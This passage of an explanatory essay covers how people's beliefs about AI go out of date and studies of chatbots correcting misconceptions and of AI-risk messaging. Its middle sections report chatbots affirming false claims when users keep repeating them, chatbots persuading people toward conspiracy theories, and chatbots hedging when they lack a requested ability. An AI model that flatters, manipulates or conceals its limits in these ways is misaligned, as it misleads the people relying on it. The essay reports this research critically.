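pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs rises only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. That is small, but it doesn't shrink, so with enough points the new arrangements beat the old grid by any factor you like.

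OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. The proof is new knowledge because it settles an 80-year-old question, even if one could call it a remix of tools that number theorists already had.

Nelson did write "reliably", and one proof can't show how often a model succeeds. Lin describes broader evidence from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes solutions and a program scores them. On 67 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on several others. Systems like this have a program to check their answers, so the results are weaker evidence about fields where nobody can check an answer quickly.

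Some of the essay is still accurate. Nelson's main subject was the human labour behind chatbots, including Kenyan workers who labelled violent text for less than two dollars an hour, and later progress doesn't change that history. He also tested ChatGPT, which summarised *The Lord of the Rings* with few mistakes but garbled the plot of *The Left Hand of Darkness*, a less famous novel. It will always be true that ChatGPT garbled that plot in 2023. But Nelson also wrote that language models can't accurately summarise the plot of a film, and a claim that general can become false with the next model.

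Scientific American's report on the proof, *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, stated that "Genuinely new, groundbreaking ideas remain beyond the reach of current LLMs". "Current" here means May 2026. In the same article, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood called the situation "quite a different world than in December of last year", so anyone who repeats the claim should first check it against newer models.

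### "It guesses the next words"

By contrast, the answer that the Searchlight pollsters counted as correct was a fair description of a chatbot in August 2025 and still is. According to *How do people think AI works?*, they marked people right for saying that a chatbot is "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". That description also fits the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture, which was a large language model too.

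People can now conclude less about a chatbot's abilities from the description of it as a word predictor. In 2023, someone who reasoned that a chatbot can't prove anything new because it only guesses words would have made mostly accurate predictions. The reasoning was bad even then, but nothing exposed it. Nelson's essay similarly moves from explaining word prediction to listing things that ChatGPT can't do.

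This is the first misconception on Lin's list: treating next-word prediction as a complete explanation. The poll option doesn't include the word "just", so choosing it isn't a mistake. But a teacher who stops there leaves students to assume that the model just predicts the next word.

### An answer key from 2021

Older quizzes show how a test of AI knowledge can go out of date. The Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle, gave 1,547 US adults a 20-question quiz between 13 and 15 July 2021, GeekWire reported. Only 16% passed. The institute described most Americans as "AI illiterate" in *America needs AI literacy now* (DeCario, 2023).

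According to *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, the quiz marked 79% of people wrong for believing that AI can write basic software by itself. By April 2026, OpenAI's Codex could spend an hour reorganising an entire code base. Reversing that one answer would raise the average score. If 79% said "true", at most 21% said "false", so the gain is at least

(0.79 − 0.21) / 20 = 0.029,

or about 3 percentage points from a single question. The quiz also marked 70% wrong for thinking that AI is one program that can do a broad range of tasks. That statement is still false if it means that all AI is a single program. But DeCario's explanation, that AI programs "are able to perform only narrow, well-specified tasks", no longer holds.

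Many of the 79% were probably guessing or had overestimated the AI of 2021, so they don't deserve credit for foresight. But anyone who learned the official answers in 2021 and remembered them would now know less about AI's abilities than many people who failed. The institute's researchers anticipated this problem and asked who would keep such a standard up to date. The 2025 quiz by Bryson Gillette will also need updating, because one of its correct answers is that AI can't yet run a successful company.

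### Do people update their picture of AI?

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks many people don't update their opinions of AI as it changes. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that in April 2026 he described two groups who talk past each other. One group tried a free version of ChatGPT and formed an opinion after seeing it make silly mistakes. The other pays for the newest models and uses them for programming or research.

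A product can mislead people about how far AI has come. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than its text version. When he asked it how recent its knowledge was, it answered April 2024, two years earlier. People might reasonably expect the version they can talk to would be the most capable. Someone who judged AI by voice mode would have underestimated it, even though their impression of voice mode was accurate.

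Karpathy's account is an observation, not a study. In a July 2026 YouGov poll of 1,110 US citizens, people who used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never did to rate it above humans at three types of reasoning, which fits his account. But people who already think highly of AI probably use it more, which could also explain the result. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people from an early model to a later one, and nobody seems to have published such a study.

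The closest experiment lasted only one session. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed data from 240 people who each saw 30 AI answers about grammar, travel planning and images. After each answer, they learned whether it was correct and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. The estimate didn't change in 67.3% of cases.

That sounds like stubbornness, but sensible people would often move very little. The researchers compared the estimates with a benchmark,

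*p*′ = (*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*),

where *p* is the person's starting estimate, *S* is how many past answers that estimate is worth, and *c* and *f* are the numbers of correct and wrong answers since. Take someone who starts at 70% with *S* = 10. One correct answer should raise the estimate to 72.7%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 63.6%. A person who thinks in round numbers might well leave it at 70% after a correct answer. Biswas and colleagues make the same point and warn that an unchanged number doesn't prove an unchanged belief. When people did change their estimates, the changes were on average close to the benchmark in size.

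People also have to infer from one answer how reliable the next will be. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect*, a 2024 analysis of how people generalise, describes how this can go wrong. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic. The second model is more capable, but its success at the harder calculus encourages people to trust it with the easier kind, so they may end up with more wrong answers. Learning something true about a model's ability at one task can therefore lead people to a false belief about another.

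Evidence is mixed on whether the public overestimates or underestimates AI. People underestimated some of AI's alarming abilities in the Bryson Gillette quiz. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), by contrast, people overestimated how much AI helps with simple tasks. They also misjudged their own use of AI, since almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% did.

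*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of staff at Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude. The public's view may be out of date, or the staff may be too optimistic about their own product. No test can settle that yet, because both groups are making forecasts.

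Better data may come. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025 and plans to repeat the survey as models improve, and *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* compares American adults in 2021 and 2023. Both focus on attitudes, though, which can change without any change in what people think AI can do. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for ways to measure how people revise their beliefs about chatbots over time.

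### Should every claim carry a date?

Lin advises naming a model's tools and settings, and he labels his own table of publishers' AI policies as correct on 1 April 2026. Two of those policies warn authors that some language models have no information from after a certain date. Lin recommends that authors ask whether the system they used relies only on its training or also searches for current information, and how they checked the important claims.

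Whether "GPT-4 helps doctors diagnose" is true depends on how doctors use it, so adding a date to the claim isn't enough. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors with ordinary resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with ordinary resources. In a follow-up trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined their views, and doctors then scored 82–85%, compared with 75% for those with ordinary resources.

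Teaching people to check for themselves avoids some of this, because the habit stays useful when the facts change. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which more than a quarter of Americans said they had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week. Useful checks include opening a cited page and asking the same question twice, as the computer scientist did with the Harrison books. Asking a chatbot about itself is less dependable. In Skeptic's transcript, one version of ChatGPT gave the date as 8 November 2021, twenty months too early.

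The main objection to qualified statements is that people forget them. "Chatbots don't look things up" is easier to remember than "this chatbot, with search switched off, in 2023, didn't look things up." The phrase "stochastic parrots" lost its original context in much this way. Adding an explanation helped students retain corrections of neuromyths, but unlike a date, an explanation gives people a reason to connect ideas. No experiment seems to have compared dated and undated corrections about AI.

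Whether the extra words are worth it depends on how fast the fact changes. Suppose a share *m* of readers remember the plain claim and a smaller share *q* remember the dated one, and let *r* be the chance that the fact has changed by the time they need it. Count a correct belief as 1 and an outdated one as −1. The plain claim is then worth *m*(1 − *r*) − *mr*, or *m*(1 − 2*r*). If everyone who remembers the date checks before relying on the claim, the dated version is worth *q*, so the plain claim is better only when

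*r* < (1 − *q*/*m*) / 2.

With invented figures of 60% for *m* and 40% for *q*, the limit is one in six. The chance that the correct answer will change within a few years is probably below that limit for how a language model produces text, so a sentence without a date will do. It is probably above the limit for whether a given product searches the web, or what the best models can't do. The calculation overstates the benefit of adding a date, because some people who remember the date still won't check whether the claim is current.

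A writer can therefore state briefly what is unlikely to change and date only what might. For example: "A chatbot writes its reply a word or so at a time, from patterns it learned in training. As of December 2026, many chatbots search the web first. Look for links, and open one before you rely on the answer." If the middle sentence goes out of date, the last one will still help, because a reader who finds no links will know to look elsewhere.

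## Can a chatbot correct misconceptions?

A refutation text gives every reader the same argument, but people can hold the same misconception for different reasons. Someone might think that a chatbot looks up its answers because a reply came with links, because computers store things, or because the chatbot once recited a poem word for word. A text that deals only with the links doesn't address the other two reasons. A tutor would ask for the person's reason before responding to it, and a chatbot can do the same for millions of people.

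*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) cites an experiment with teachers in which refutation texts that responded to each teacher's earlier answers changed beliefs more than a generic refutation did. But the researchers had to write the responses in advance, so they could answer only the reasons they had anticipated.

### Arguing about conspiracy theories

Most experiments with corrective chatbots borrow their method from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). People described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against it over three rounds of messages, addressing the reasons each person had given. A comparison group chatted with the model about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect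 was still there two months later.

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 include 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Nyhan, who first reported the backfire effect, has reproduced the results with his students in two independent experiments.

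*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) describes two more experiments, with 2,193 American adults, that tested why the conversations work. The first changed one feature of the conversation at a time. People rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after, and the ratings started at about 80.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
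| Much shorter replies | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the facts reduced the effect by about two-thirds. None of the other versions differed detectably from the standard one, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points.

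In the second experiment, some people read a single message from the model. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after a full conversation and 1.4 after a chat about something else. The single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (95% interval 58% to 101%). Conversation seems to matter more in politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that two models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a fixed message, compared with just over 25% in the conspiracy experiment. The political effects also faded more, with 36–42% remaining after a month.

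The single message about conspiracies was still tailored to each person, because the model had read their reasons before writing it. Neither experiment gave people a factual text that ignored their reasons, so the results don't show how much the tailoring adds. *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026) reports experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. A chatbot that addressed each person's claim reduced their confidence in it more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong did.

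### Psychology, physics and money

Belief in conspiracy theories often comes with a distrust of institutions, whereas a myth about the brain is usually just a factual mistake. Corbett and Tangen tested whether the method also worked on such mistakes. They asked 375 adults to rate 16 statements about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains or that body language reveals when someone is lying. Each person then explained why they believed the one they had rated highest.

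The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first discussed the statement for three rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that had been told to refute it. The second group read a textbook-style passage of similar length, and the third chatted with the model about something unrelated. The table shows average belief in the statement, out of 100, among people who completed every survey.

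| Group | Before | Straight after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective conversation | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated conversation | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The corrective conversation reduced belief in the myth more than the passage did, both immediately and after ten days. After two months its lead was about 8 points (interval −1 to 17) and no longer statistically reliable. Corbett and Tangen describe the two groups as converging, but the interval also includes a lead as large as the original one. Both groups still believed the myth less than people who had talked about something else.

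The unrelated group's belief fell by 14 points without any correction. The researchers had picked each person's highest rating, and extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the next time. This decline accounts for about two-thirds of the apparent fading of the chatbot's effect. The people the chatbot had corrected regained only about 5 of the 39 points they had lost.

The textbook passage was also a weak comparison, because Corbett and Tangen designed it to address the misconception indirectly, through accurate explanation, not as a refutation text. Some of the chatbot's early lead may therefore have come from refuting the myth rather than from the conversational format. The conversation also corrected only the myth it covered, and belief in the other 15 myths fell no more than it did in the other groups. If the same holds for beliefs about AI, each misconception would need its own conversation.

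Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, tried the method on physics with 165 university students and included 141 in the analysis. The students took a 30-question test of basic mechanics whose wrong answers match common misconceptions about force and motion. Half then discussed each of their mistakes with GPT-4o, and the other half discussed famous physicists with it. All the students later took a second test on the same concepts.

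Scores rose from 50.7% to 73.2% among students who discussed their mistakes, and from 51.5% to 62.7% among those who discussed physicists. The second group's gain probably reflects practice, because those students had also seen which questions they got wrong and explained their reasoning. The chatbot therefore added about 10 points. The researchers compared it with no physics teaching rather than with a text. They also gave the second test in the same session, so we can't tell whether the gain lasted.

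The researchers had told students to treat the chatbot as a classmate who might get up to 40% of the questions wrong. This warning was about right, since GPT-4o answered only 59% of the first test correctly, even with written descriptions of the diagrams. Some early evidence suggested that students improved whether or not the chatbot was right, perhaps because arguing with it made them think again.

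In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) studied misconceptions about money, such as the belief that past performance reliably predicts the market. In their first study, they gave GPT-4o arguments from finance professors and told it to correct each participant's strongest misconception. On a scale from −100 to 100, belief in the misconception fell about 30 points more than belief in statements with no right answer. The change remained ten days later among participants who returned.

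Their second study, with 721 people in the analysis, tested whether the instruction to correct was necessary. Belief fell by about 49 points more among people who talked to a chatbot with that instruction than among people who only defined some financial terms. A second group talked to a chatbot told only to discuss the belief, and a third wrote down their own reasons for holding it. On average, belief in these two groups changed no more than it did among the people who defined terms.

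Some people's misconceptions grew stronger, which the averages don't show. Ross and colleagues called a belief entrenched if it grew stronger by at least 5 points. This happened to 10.8% of the people who defined terms, about 20% of those who wrote down their reasons and 27.6% of those who had the undirected conversation. Since average belief in the undirected group barely moved, other people in it must have shifted towards the correct view. The model's replies may have moved people in both directions. When the researchers had GPT-4o rate its agreement with each statement five times, the ratings varied, and on average it agreed with several of the misconceptions.

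The 49-point estimate may be somewhat too high. The researchers excluded people who sent fewer than three relevant messages, but only from the group that received corrections. They kept 76% of that group and at least 95% of the others. People who ignored the chatbot had probably changed their minds least. A third study found that explanations pitched well below a person's own financial knowledge worked about half as well as explanations at the right level, and people found them less convincing.

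### Do warnings block accurate corrections too?

A chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a view that conflicts with the consensus among academic economists, such as the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the opposing party. The strongest version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

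Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less (95% interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. People who had seen the warning wrote more and argued more. A milder message, about biases that developers try to correct, weakened the correction significantly less.

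This is direct evidence that a warning can block accurate corrections. However, the consensus among economists is less settled than the physics of a thrown ball, and some participants may have had reasonable objections.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested a short warning that language models can sound confident while being wrong, and that someone can instruct them to persuade people by presenting information selectively. The warning did not mention political parties. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot argued against each person's view on housing or another political question. People who had read the warning changed their views about 48% less (95% interval 37% to 59%). Their general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

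The warning protected people on questions where both sides have reasonable arguments, but the researchers say its effect on factual corrections still needs testing. The closest evidence comes from the experiment on conspiracy theories, where some people learned in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. The AI's effect on them was 1.8 points smaller, with an interval from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. This suggests little or no loss, but is also compatible with losing a quarter or even half of the effect.

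Labelling a message as AI-generated seems, on its own, to have very little effect on how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans the same messages about public policy, labelled as an AI's work, labelled as a human expert's or left unlabelled. The messages moved opinions by about 10 points whatever the label. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a similar result for conversations with nearly 1,000 people. People seem to resist a message when they have reason to suspect the motive behind it.

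Whether a warning does more good than harm depends partly on how often chatbots mislead people. Suppose that a share *s* of the persuasive conversations people have would mislead them and the rest would correct them, and that both kinds move beliefs equally far. If a warning weakens misleading conversations by *v* and accurate ones by *w*, it helps overall when

*s* > *w* / (*v* + *w*).

With 48% for *v* and 28% for *w*, the limit is about 37%. The values of *v* and *w* come from different warnings on different subjects, so this is only an illustration. To get a real answer, researchers would have to test the same warning in both kinds of conversation. The ideal warning would have a large *v* and a *w* near zero, meaning it would help people judge arguments without making them suspicious of all arguments.

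### Talking to a chatbot about chatbots

No one seems to have published an experiment in which a chatbot corrected people's beliefs about chatbots or the risks of AI. The closest is *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which studied manipulative conversations with 1,035 people and covered, among other beliefs, the belief that AI can provide emotional support. That statement is open to interpretation, and the study was about manipulation, so it provides little evidence about correction.

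Records of ordinary conversations give some idea of what chatbots do without special instructions. O'Brien and colleagues used such records to examine how chatbots replied to users who seemed to expect an ability the chatbot lacked. Only a minority of the conversations included an explicit refusal. Sometimes the chatbot hedged, and sometimes it offered a different solution without explaining why. A user who asks a chatbot to open a file and gets general advice about such files may never learn that it couldn't open the file. If the financial study is a guide, a conversation that leaves a mistaken belief unchallenged may strengthen that belief.

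Those conversations took place in 2023 and 2024, and newer models may be more forthright. However, *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven language models in which users repeated the same false statement within one conversation. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of the replies affirmed the statement. Someone who keeps insisting that a chatbot has a database of answers could therefore get it to agree.

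A chatbot can also be wrong about itself. A model learns about chatbots from text written before its training ended, when the finished product did not yet exist. Unless the developer describes the product in the model's standing instructions, the model may describe an older one, for instance by denying that it can search the web when it can. Conversation can also make a chatbot seem humanlike within a few minutes, so a friendly, patient explanation of word prediction could help someone understand the mechanism better while making them feel more strongly that they are talking to a person.

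The database belief would be a good first test because it has a settled answer. Researchers could ask people who hold it to explain why, then randomly assign them to a tailored conversation, a tailored message, a refutation text or a chat about something else. Including a proper refutation text would fill the gap in the psychology study. A follow-up a month later would show whether any difference lasted.

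### When a product describes itself

If the chatbot in such a test were ChatGPT or Claude, the company that sells it would also have trained it and written its instructions. That company has an interest in what people believe about how accurate the chatbot is, what the company does with their conversations and how dangerous AI is. The company might play down the risks to keep customers, or play up the power of its models to attract investors.

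*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talked to a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots could raise belief as well as lower it. Instructing them to stick to accurate information sharply reduced the misleading effect, but the company or another developer decides whether to give that instruction.

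The best reply to this worry is that outsiders can check what a chatbot tells people. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker examined claims from the original conspiracy conversations and rated 99.2% true, 0.8% misleading and none false. Anyone could check a chatbot's statements about AI in the same way, and could ask several companies' chatbots the same questions to see whether each describes its own maker more favorably.

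Checking claims one at a time can miss misleading omissions. Google's figure of five drops of water per prompt, for example, left out the water used by power stations. A chatbot could likewise say only true things about its maker and still mislead by leaving things out. Outsiders can check whether a chatbot links to its sources, but only the company can check which conversations it used for training. These problems matter least when the chatbot explains the general mechanism of word prediction, which researchers outside the companies understand well. A university or library could also run the lesson on a model whose weights are public.

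However accurate a chatbot is, it cannot settle questions about AI that experts still dispute. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. A chatbot can correct someone who thinks that no expert is worried, since 78% of those surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But there is no established figure it could use to correct someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% or at 50%. If a company instructed its chatbot to move that person towards the company's own estimate, the conversation would be political persuasion, even if everything the chatbot said were true.

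## Do messages about AI risk change what people believe?

Like chatbot companies, campaigners, journalists and researchers have an interest in what people think about AI risk. Some of their warnings, news reports and public talks correct factual errors. But experts dispute the chance of an AI catastrophe, so a message that raises someone's estimate from 5% to 20% is persuasion rather than correction. Experiments can therefore show whether such messages change people's estimates, but not whether the new estimates are more accurate.

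### How far apart are the experts?

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. In one question, they asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, because some researchers gave much higher figures.

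Experts also disagree about how seriously to take the subject. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the 2025 survey described earlier, 43% of the experts agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. More than three-quarters agreed that researchers should be concerned about these risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. People who work on AI safety mostly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, while academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people who received the survey answered it, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

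Severin Field, who ran the survey, suspects that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. About 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It may also be that people read about safety because they are already worried. And a sceptic could argue that some of the worry comes from unfamiliarity with machine learning, because the most worried experts knew slightly less about some of its standard methods.

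Field tested whether reading about AI risk would change experts' level of concern. The survey randomly gave each expert one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Experts became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

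A newer survey shows how much the answers depend on how fast AI improves. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The table shows their median estimates from May and June 2026.

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
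|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Two experts who agree about the danger of very advanced AI could therefore give different estimates if they expect it to arrive at different times.

Estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030 if the world carries on as usual. Their examples of catastrophe were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. The 1% in the table uses a much higher threshold, a tenth of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people. A journalist could accurately report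 either figure as experts' estimate of the chance of an "AI catastrophe".

### Could a message about consensus work?

Climate campaigners often tell people that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. The scientists agree on a finding about the world, and the message corrects a misconception because many people underestimate that agreement. The closest equivalent for AI is that most experts in Field's survey thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But this is a judgement about what researchers should pay attention to, not a finding about what will happen. Readers could easily take it to mean that most experts expect a catastrophe, which would be a new misconception.

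Telling people experts' estimates of the risk may make them less worried. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the main one. People estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was and estimated the risk again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates.

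That argument said experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. But the people in the poll had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. A commenter on the post suggested that they had moved towards the experts' number. If a person gives the expert figure *e* a weight *w* and keeps the rest of the weight on their own estimate *p*, their estimate changes by

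*w* × (*e* − *p*).

With a weight of 0.1, someone at 24% would lower their estimate by 1.9 percentage points, while someone at 1% would raise it by 0.4. A campaigner trying to raise concern would call the drop a failure, but it is a sensible response from someone who trusts experts.

The poll can't show whether the message corrected anyone, because it didn't include a question about what people thought experts believed. A better test would collect both people's own estimates and their guesses at the median expert's, since only the guesses can be checked. The public isn't always more worried than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%.

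### Arguments and counterarguments

The other arguments in the AI Impacts poll had little effect. In the main round, 20% of people (roughly 100) raised their estimate, 15% (roughly 75) lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. The test for paired answers used earlier for the Finnish students gives (100 − 75) / √175, or about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 2.

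One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was the third worst at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. Some answers were hard to make sense of. One person rated an argument quite compelling (4 out of 5), then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. The ranking of the real arguments is also unreliable, because each had only about 45 respondents.

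In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. In later rounds without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments explain the difference, and they probably do, but it didn't randomly decide who saw them. People who chose their estimates from buttons marked with ranges also started much lower than people who entered them another way, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal.

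If counterarguments reverse the effect, experiments that show people only one side will overstate the message's effect in public, where someone usually answers it. But respondents in the poll saw the counterarguments last. The commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply, to see whether the original argument would regain support.

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at a public event at Harvard University on why he expects advanced AI to cause human extinction. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human text. The audience asked questions at the end.

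Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 89 people answered the same survey before and after the event. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. The table groups the results by how much people said they had already heard about the subject, leaving out the one person who had heard nothing.

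| Already heard or read | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The paper's abstract emphasises the median, which rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because the median could only jump from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of the next.

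The event had no control group, and it attracted people willing to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their average estimate before the talk was about three times the mean in the survey by Grace and colleagues, although the question's wording and the date also differed. About half of the roughly 180 people in the room didn't complete both surveys. If those who left early were less impressed, the rise across the whole audience was smaller than measured. Some of those who stayed may have felt they ought to have changed their minds, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker co-wrote the paper with the person who led the conversation on stage, so both had a stake in the event going well, though they acknowledge most of these problems.

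Another weakness of the finding about newcomers is that the survey asked people about their prior knowledge only after the event. People impressed by the talk might have underestimated how much they had known before it, which would produce some of the pattern in the table.

People also became more confident in their estimates, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and confidence rose most among those who had heard only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares count this as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. It may be, but the videos about language models described earlier made people more confident in their ratings without clearly changing the ratings themselves. Experts disagree on this question, so greater confidence after one evening is not evidence that people are closer to the right answer.

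### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Alex Hanna, Emily Bender and other critics argue that warnings about extinction distract from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

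Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how serious they would be, and the third experiment asked for all three ratings.

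Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in 100 people moving up one point while the rest stay the same. On the ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, which could have been chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran.

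Allowing for the number of tests matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if no headline had any effect, testing 69 hypotheses at the usual 5% level would produce three or four "significant" results by chance.

The evidence that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms was weak and didn't replicate. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after adjustment. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. The reported figures give a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for that difference, which excludes a fall as large as the one in the second experiment. People rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen.

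In the first experiment, the extinction headlines even raised ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points. Reading about extinction may partly make people see AI as more powerful in general, and so more capable of all kinds of harm.

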